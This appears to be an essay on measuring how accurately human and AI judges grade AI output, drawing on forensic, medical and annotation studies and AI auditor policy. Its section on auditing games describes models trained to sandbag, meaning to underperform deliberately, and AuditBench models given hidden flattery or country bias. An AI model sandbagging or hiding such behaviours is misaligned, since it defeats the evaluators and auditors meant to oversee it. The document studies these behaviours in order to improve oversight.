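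The fillers did protect innocent suspects. When the suspect's print didn't match, 82% of the false matches landed on a filler instead of the suspect. A match to the suspect also became stronger evidence. It was 2.9 times as likely when the prints really matched as when they didn't, compared with 1.9 times without fillers. But "no match" became weaker evidence of innocence, as the equivalent ratio fell from 2.0 to 1.3.

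An evaluator could mix an AI system's new answer to a tax question with three answers that contain known mistakes. The grader would decide which answers a client could safely rely on, and would learn immediately if they had accepted one of the flawed ones. Hiding which answer is new would also keep the model's reputation from swaying the grader.

The method would need some changes. Only one print in a set can match, but several answers to a question can be acceptable, so the grader should judge each one separately. Some fillers should also be answers known to be good, or graders will learn that they can safely reject nearly everything. Grading would also take much longer, because graders would read four answers instead of one.

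Rath and colleagues describe another proposal, so far untested, that might avoid making the task harder. The examiner would receive two separate pairs of prints, one from the case and one mock pair with a known answer, without knowing which was which. For AI output, graders would receive each real item along with another of the same kind whose answer is known. This would double their work, but the verdict on the real item wouldn't depend on how similar the fillers were.

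### When a majority helps

Asking more people can correct mistakes that no single judge would notice. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. If the three always give the same verdict, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

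Real judges usually fall somewhere in between, because some items mislead nearly everyone. Suppose that judges are right 95% of the time on three-quarters of the items, but only 35% of the time on the other quarter, which contain a flaw that few people know to look for. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall. The last column shows what happens if their mistakes are independent within each kind of item:

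| Judges voting | All mistakes independent | Identical verdicts | A quarter of items mislead most judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 80.0% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80.0% | 80.8% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |

With 101 judges, the vote is less accurate than one judge alone, because a large panel gets almost all the misleading items wrong, even though it gets almost all the ordinary ones right. So voting helps judges catch flaws that most of them can see, but makes them more likely to overlook flaws that most of them miss. It also can't correct a standard that has shifted for the whole group.

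A majority vote worked well for Russell and colleagues' experienced readers because they relied on different cues. It would not have caught the error in a biology video from *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026). The narrator said that DNA is copied in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, when it is actually copied before the division begins. All twelve people who rated the video accepted the explanation as essentially correct, although one admitted to not knowing enough biology to judge it. The panel needed a biologist, since another rater with a similar background would probably not have helped.

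Even a biologist would have been outvoted twelve to one. An evaluator can avoid this by checking every item that any judge objects to, but this produces many more false alarms. If three independent judges each flag 16% of sound items, about 40% of sound items will draw at least one objection.

### Using an AI system to check the work

An AI judge called EduPanel did catch the mistake about DNA. It is built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Dong and colleagues looked for other cases where it had flagged something the human raters missed. They found 16, but call this an upper limit because some may just be differences of opinion.

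An AI critic is useful only if people can tell when it is wrong. The study, published in July 2026, had twelve raters, all with a degree and some teaching experience. They first scored twelve videos on their own. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores. The researchers had altered some of EduPanel's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors met their standards for a fair test.

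The raters disagreed with the planted scores 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. They caught bigger errors more often, noticing 55% of scores that were off by four points compared with 29% of those off by two.

These raters had better conditions than most judges would. They had already formed their own opinion of each video, the instructions warned them that the assistant could be wrong, and anyone could verify the planted errors by watching the video. A judge who sees the AI system's opinion first might well catch fewer errors.

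Raters seldom changed their own scores, revising 17% where EduPanel was right and 21% where its score was a planted error. Leaving a score alone is sensible when the AI judge is wrong, but it limits how much raters can gain when the judge is right.

On the items without planted errors, raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, measured against scores set by one researcher who had read EduPanel's comments. When Dong and colleagues instead used standards based only on the raters' original scores, the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No group scored the videos a second time without AI, so some or all of the gain could have come from rescoring.

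The raters also agreed with each other more after seeing EduPanel's scores, but they had all read the same advice. An evaluator who wants to take a majority vote should therefore record judges' verdicts before showing them any AI advice.

AI advice can also shift judges' standards. EduPanel scored visual qualities, such as slide design, 0.67 points too high on average. When the researchers ran the same system on a GPT model instead, this overscoring almost disappeared. If judges adjust to an assistant's standards, replacing the model behind it could change their verdicts on the same work.

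Medicine has better evidence that AI can help people find things they would otherwise miss. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for polyps, some of which can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used such software. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before they had the software and 39.5% while using it. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before and 26.7% with it, which is no clear change.

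A mark on the screen shows the doctor which spot to examine. AI critics probably help most when their objections are this easy to check, such as a missing citation. They may help much less when a judge would need to understand the subject to know whether an objection matters.

### Do people lose a skill they share with a machine?

Judges who get used to an AI assistant may become worse at working without one. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked only at examinations without AI. In the three months before the software arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the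 three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had paused its screening programme and the clinics used the time to see patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall.

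The patients may also have differed. The detection rate is the share of all patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, so it falls if fewer patients have any. It doesn't measure the share of adenomas that doctors caught, because nobody knows how many they missed. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before it arrived. That could be chance, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. However, more of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas.

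Much of the fall came from a few doctors. The five women's detection rate dropped by 15.1 points, while the 14 men's dropped by 2.9, which could easily be chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. The Norwegian trial found none. Experienced doctors found polyps in 28.3% of patients at the start and 27.2% after the software was removed. A small loss is still possible, because the margin of error allows for a fall of about five percentage points. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could also have hidden a loss.

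The Polish doctors also alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may still have known how to find adenomas but searched less carefully because they were used to the software pointing them out. A grader who uses an AI critic for some reports and not others would be in the Polish doctors' position.

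Training with AI might even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI did better in later examinations, but they studied only six doctors.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that practising a task less isn't necessarily harmful, because people can give their attention to something else. They recommend regular periods of work without AI and separate checks of how well doctors perform with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant their study to raise the question, not settle it.

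Testing graders without their AI assistant makes sense even if it is uncertain that they lose skill, because the assistant can hide a loss. Suppose an AI critic catches 70% of the flaws in a set of reports, and a grader working alone catches 60%. If their misses are independent and the grader accepts every correct objection, together they catch 88%. If the grader then becomes careless and catches only 30% alone, the pair still catches 79%. A test with the critic switched on would show a drop of nine points, although the share of flaws the grader catches alone had halved.

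The loss matters more when a new generator has flaws that the critic usually misses. If the critic now catches only 20% of them, it and the careful grader would together catch 68%, but with the careless grader the total would be only 44%.

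## How should an AI evaluation programme test its judges?

AI companies publish much more about how they choose human judges than about how often those judges are wrong. For GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited people with at least four years' experience in their occupation, who also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. They accepted fewer than one in ten applicants to write tasks, and brought in additional experts to grade the results. This screening keeps out unqualified people, but it can't show how well someone will judge a model released six months later.

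GDPval reports how often its graders agreed about each model. They agreed most about the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. The overall agreement rate of 71% therefore applies to the models of 2025, and the same graders might well agree less about better ones.

A common check on cheaper ratings is the *golden question*, an item whose answer the people running the evaluation already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an experiment with 90 workers on Prolific, a site where researchers hire people for online tasks. Each worker compared nine pairs of answers, two of which were golden questions, and earned a bonus for getting both right. For half the workers the golden questions were recognisable as checks, and for the other half they looked like any other item. The disguised questions separated careful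 workers from careless ones better. But with only two golden questions, somebody choosing at random would get both right a quarter of the time.

Outsiders usually can't check the ratings that developers use for training. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the preference datasets available to researchers typically contain only a request, the competing answers and a label for the preferred one. Without a date and a rater code for each label, nobody can tell from such data whether a rater's standards changed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical text in one dataset received ratings across the whole scale, and suggests showing raters the same item twice. Some developers have deliberately done little checking. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic researchers in 2022 removed a few workers who performed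 very poorly but didn't filter the rest by agreement, hoping that a large and varied set of labels would make up for it.

No AI company or rating platform seems to routinely publish its judges' hit rates and false-alarm rates for each generator, with the dates of the measurements.

### Testing auditors with planted flaws

Auditors who inspect a whole AI model are harder to test than people who grade single answers. Researchers have tried testing them with *auditing games*, in which one team builds models with hidden flaws and another team looks for them. The builders know what the flaws are, so the game can also serve as a proficiency test.

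*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one is able to. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three were harmless, but the builders had given some of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to arouse suspicion. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the sandbaggers, so they were right about one model in five. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right.

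This doesn't show that the auditors were worse than chance, because somebody tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate an error rate from one team and so few models. Auditing more models would help, but the first phase took 32 person-hours per model. At that rate, auditing the 69 models needed to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% would take about 2,200 person-hours.

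Two features of the game are worth copying. Including harmless models revealed false alarms that a set of five flawed models would have hidden. The auditors also had to state how likely each model was to be sandbagging, and could win only by giving every sandbagger at least 90% and every harmless model no more than 50%. Their methods had mostly worked in an easier practice round, where the builders made only a token effort, so a proficiency test at that level would have made the auditors look much more capable.

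In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. Their auditor, itself an AI system, found the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation and 58% with the best extra tool. That tool helped a lot when the researchers had planted the behaviour by training the model on documents describing it, but much less when they had used example conversations. An auditor could therefore pass or fail a test of the same behaviours depending on how they were planted.

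AuditBench can't supply a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a flaw and the auditor gets ten guesses. The models are also public, so human auditors who took the test might already know the answers.

### Twenty graders for a year

A programme can afford to test properly how well its judges grade single reports. Suppose twenty experts check an AI system's reports for serious errors, and the developer replaces the system every quarter. Each expert works 100 hours a month at $100 an hour and grades one report an hour. With each verdict, the expert states the percentage chance that the verdict is right.

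The programme has $450,000 a year for testing, not counting the salaries of the people who run the tests. Of this, $240,000 pays for 2,400 hours of grading test items, and $135,000 pays for preparing 450 items at three hours each. The other $75,000 is a reserve of 750 hours for retests and for regrading old work. This is each grader's workload:

| Reports per grader | First month of the quarter | Each later month |
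|---|---|---|
| Blind items from the current generator | 10 | 5 |
| Frozen items | 10 | 0 |
| Ordinary work | 80 | 95 |

Half the test items contain a serious error. The items from the current generator are new each quarter. The 50 frozen items stay the same all year, but four new graders judge each one every quarter, so no grader sees the same item twice.

In the first month of each quarter, the graders give 100 verdicts on flawed reports from the new generator and 100 on sound ones. In January they catch 80% of the flaws and wrongly flag 15% of the sound reports. After that, the programme retests the whole team whenever the graders catch 72 or fewer of the 100 flaws, or wrongly flag 22 or more of the sound reports. If the graders' underlying rates haven't changed, each limit should be reached only 3–4% of the time. If they now catch only 65% of flaws on average, the first limit will trigger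 a retest 94% of the time.

These figures assume that every verdict is independent. But four graders judge each item, so a few unusually hard flaws could raise the false-alarm risk for the first limit to about 7%. The programme should therefore check its answer key and its hardest items before blaming the graders.

Here are invented results for the first month of each quarter:

| | New generator: flaws caught | New generator: sound reports flagged | Frozen items: flaws caught | Frozen items: sound reports flagged |
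|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80% | 15% | 82% | 14% |
| April | 62% | 15% | 81% | 15% |
| July | 60% | 7% | 66% | 6% |
| October | 79% | 16% | 80% | 14% |

In April the graders do as well as before on the frozen items, so the drop comes from the new generator. The programme shows the graders the errors they missed, explains how they could have spotted each one, and tests them again on fresh items.

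The programme also has to correct its published figures using April's error rates. If the graders flagged 30% of ordinary reports in April, using January's rates would put the true share of flawed reports at 23%, instead of the 32% that April's rates give.

If the graders were still 83% sure on average, as in January, they would now be about 9 points overconfident. The programme can still use their confidence ratings to choose which reports get a second opinion, as long as graders are less sure on the test items they get wrong.

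In July, the graders catch about as many flaws in the new generator's reports as they did in April. But this time they also catch fewer flaws in the frozen items, and they wrongly flag fewer sound ones. Their *d'* on the frozen items is still about 2, so they have become more lenient without losing skill. Training them to spot new kinds of error would waste money. They need to discuss borderline reports and agree again on what counts as serious.

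### When one grader fails

By October the team has recovered, but one grader gets 9 of the first month's 20 test items wrong. Under the programme's rule, anyone who gets 8 or more wrong takes another 20 items, and anyone who gets 8 or more of those wrong is suspended. This grader gets 10 of the second 20 wrong.

A competent grader who gets 20% of items wrong has a 3% chance of having to take the second test and a 0.1% chance of failing both. With twenty such graders tested four times a year, the programme would wrongly suspend one about once every twelve years. But requiring two failures also makes poor graders harder to catch, and one who gets 40% of items wrong has only a 34% chance of being suspended in any one quarter. Keeping a running score across quarters would catch more of these graders.

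In April and July, when the whole team had got worse, the programme would apply this rule only after retraining everyone. Otherwise it would suspend people because the generator's outputs had become harder to judge.

A suspended grader gets training and can return after making at most five mistakes on 20 new items. A grader with a 20% error rate would pass 80% of the time, and one with a 40% error rate would pass 13% of the time.

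The grader's old verdicts are a harder problem. The grader last did well over a full month of testing in July, and has judged 270 ordinary reports since then. The programme withdraws those verdicts from its published figures and from any training data, tells the people who used them, and has colleagues regrade the reports without seeing the original verdicts. Regrading costs $27,000. The programme regrades all 270 reports rather than only October's 80, which would be cheaper, because ten frozen items and ten new ones are too few to establish that the grader struggles only with the newest generator.

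Some of these choices have much better support than others:

| Choice | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Disguising the test items | Evidence from clinical laboratories, which scored lower on disguised samples, and from golden questions |
| Using frozen items | Evidence from Arena's voters, but not from expert graders |
| Retesting after each release | Evidence that people's accuracy depends on the generator |
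| Teaching the new generator's own flaws | Evidence from AI-made faces, but not from professional work |
| Hiding the first verdict during regrading | Evidence that firearms verifiers disagree more often when they can't see the first conclusion |
| Asking for confidence | Evidence that surer people are often more accurate, but none that confidence falls when a new generator makes them worse |
| The limits for retesting and suspension | Arithmetic, after a judgment about how large a drop matters |
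| Spending 10% of graders' time on tests | Judgment |
| Regrading back to the last good month | Judgment |

A programme that grades medical advice might reasonably spend more than 10%, and one that ranks chatbots for fun might spend much less.

### Who should set the tests

The head of a grading department has a reason to prefer easy tests. According to Hundl and colleagues, the Quality Division that runs blind tests at the Houston crime laboratory reports directly to executive management. A section head who dislikes the results would therefore have to raise the matter with the executives. Since 2017, the laboratory's software has also been able to hide mock cases from everyone outside the division.

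But executives also care about how their organisation looks. PCAST, the US presidential advisory council, wanted people with no stake in the outcome to run or oversee studies of examiners' accuracy. An outside company can still have a stake. Collaborative Testing Services is independent of the laboratories that take its tests, but those laboratories are its customers, so it faces commercial pressure to make the tests easier.

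An AI evaluation programme could have a unit outside the grading department run the tests day to day. An outside body on a fixed contract could write perhaps a fifth of the test items without showing them to anyone in the programme beforehand. If graders caught 90% of the flaws in the in-house items but 65% in the outside body's, the in-house items would probably be too easy, or their answers might have leaked. The programme should publish both figures with examples of retired items, because a pass rate alone doesn't show how hard the test was.

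An AI system's developer is often the best source of the system's real mistakes, because it sees so many of them. The developer can supply mistakes for the test but shouldn't choose which ones are used, because a developer that wants good grades for its system benefits if judges never practise on the errors they tend to miss.

### What governments ask of auditors

Outside auditing of AI companies is about to grow quickly. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six companies each agreed to four layers of checks: controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator to assess them independently, and a board committee to oversee everything (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies must hire the auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards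 for the controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and so stands to gain from stricter requirements, but the gap is real. Desai's proposals include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of assessors' work. None of these would test whether an assessor can find a planted flaw. The companies could still write such a test into their internal standards in January.

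The dispute in Congress is about whether the government should license evaluators. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would require them to register with the Commerce Department. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that an AI company could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and the department couldn't set standards for them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". A fee that doesn't depend on the result wouldn't prevent this, because the AI company could hire a different auditor the next year.

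The rival FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would license evaluators. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the rules the responsible official would have to write, including rules on conflicts of interest, minimum requirements for assessments, and when an evaluator must take corrective action or lose its licence. The list doesn't include a test of evaluators' accuracy, though the official could presumably make one a minimum requirement.

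Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, praises the government's power to revoke a licence when an evaluator's work "does not hold up in the field". Revocation is a real sanction, but it may come very late. The bill covers catastrophic risks, and catastrophes are rare, so an evaluator could miss most dangerous flaws for years without anybody finding out. Testing evaluators on models with planted flaws would reveal the problem sooner.

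New York's RAISE Act requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but doesn't require them to use any, according to *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*.

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint experts to evaluate general-purpose AI models. They must have expertise in AI, be independent of AI providers, and be able to work "diligently, accurately and objectively", but the Act doesn't require anyone to measure their accuracy. The Commission could test candidates' accuracy by giving them a few models to examine, some with planted flaws and some without.
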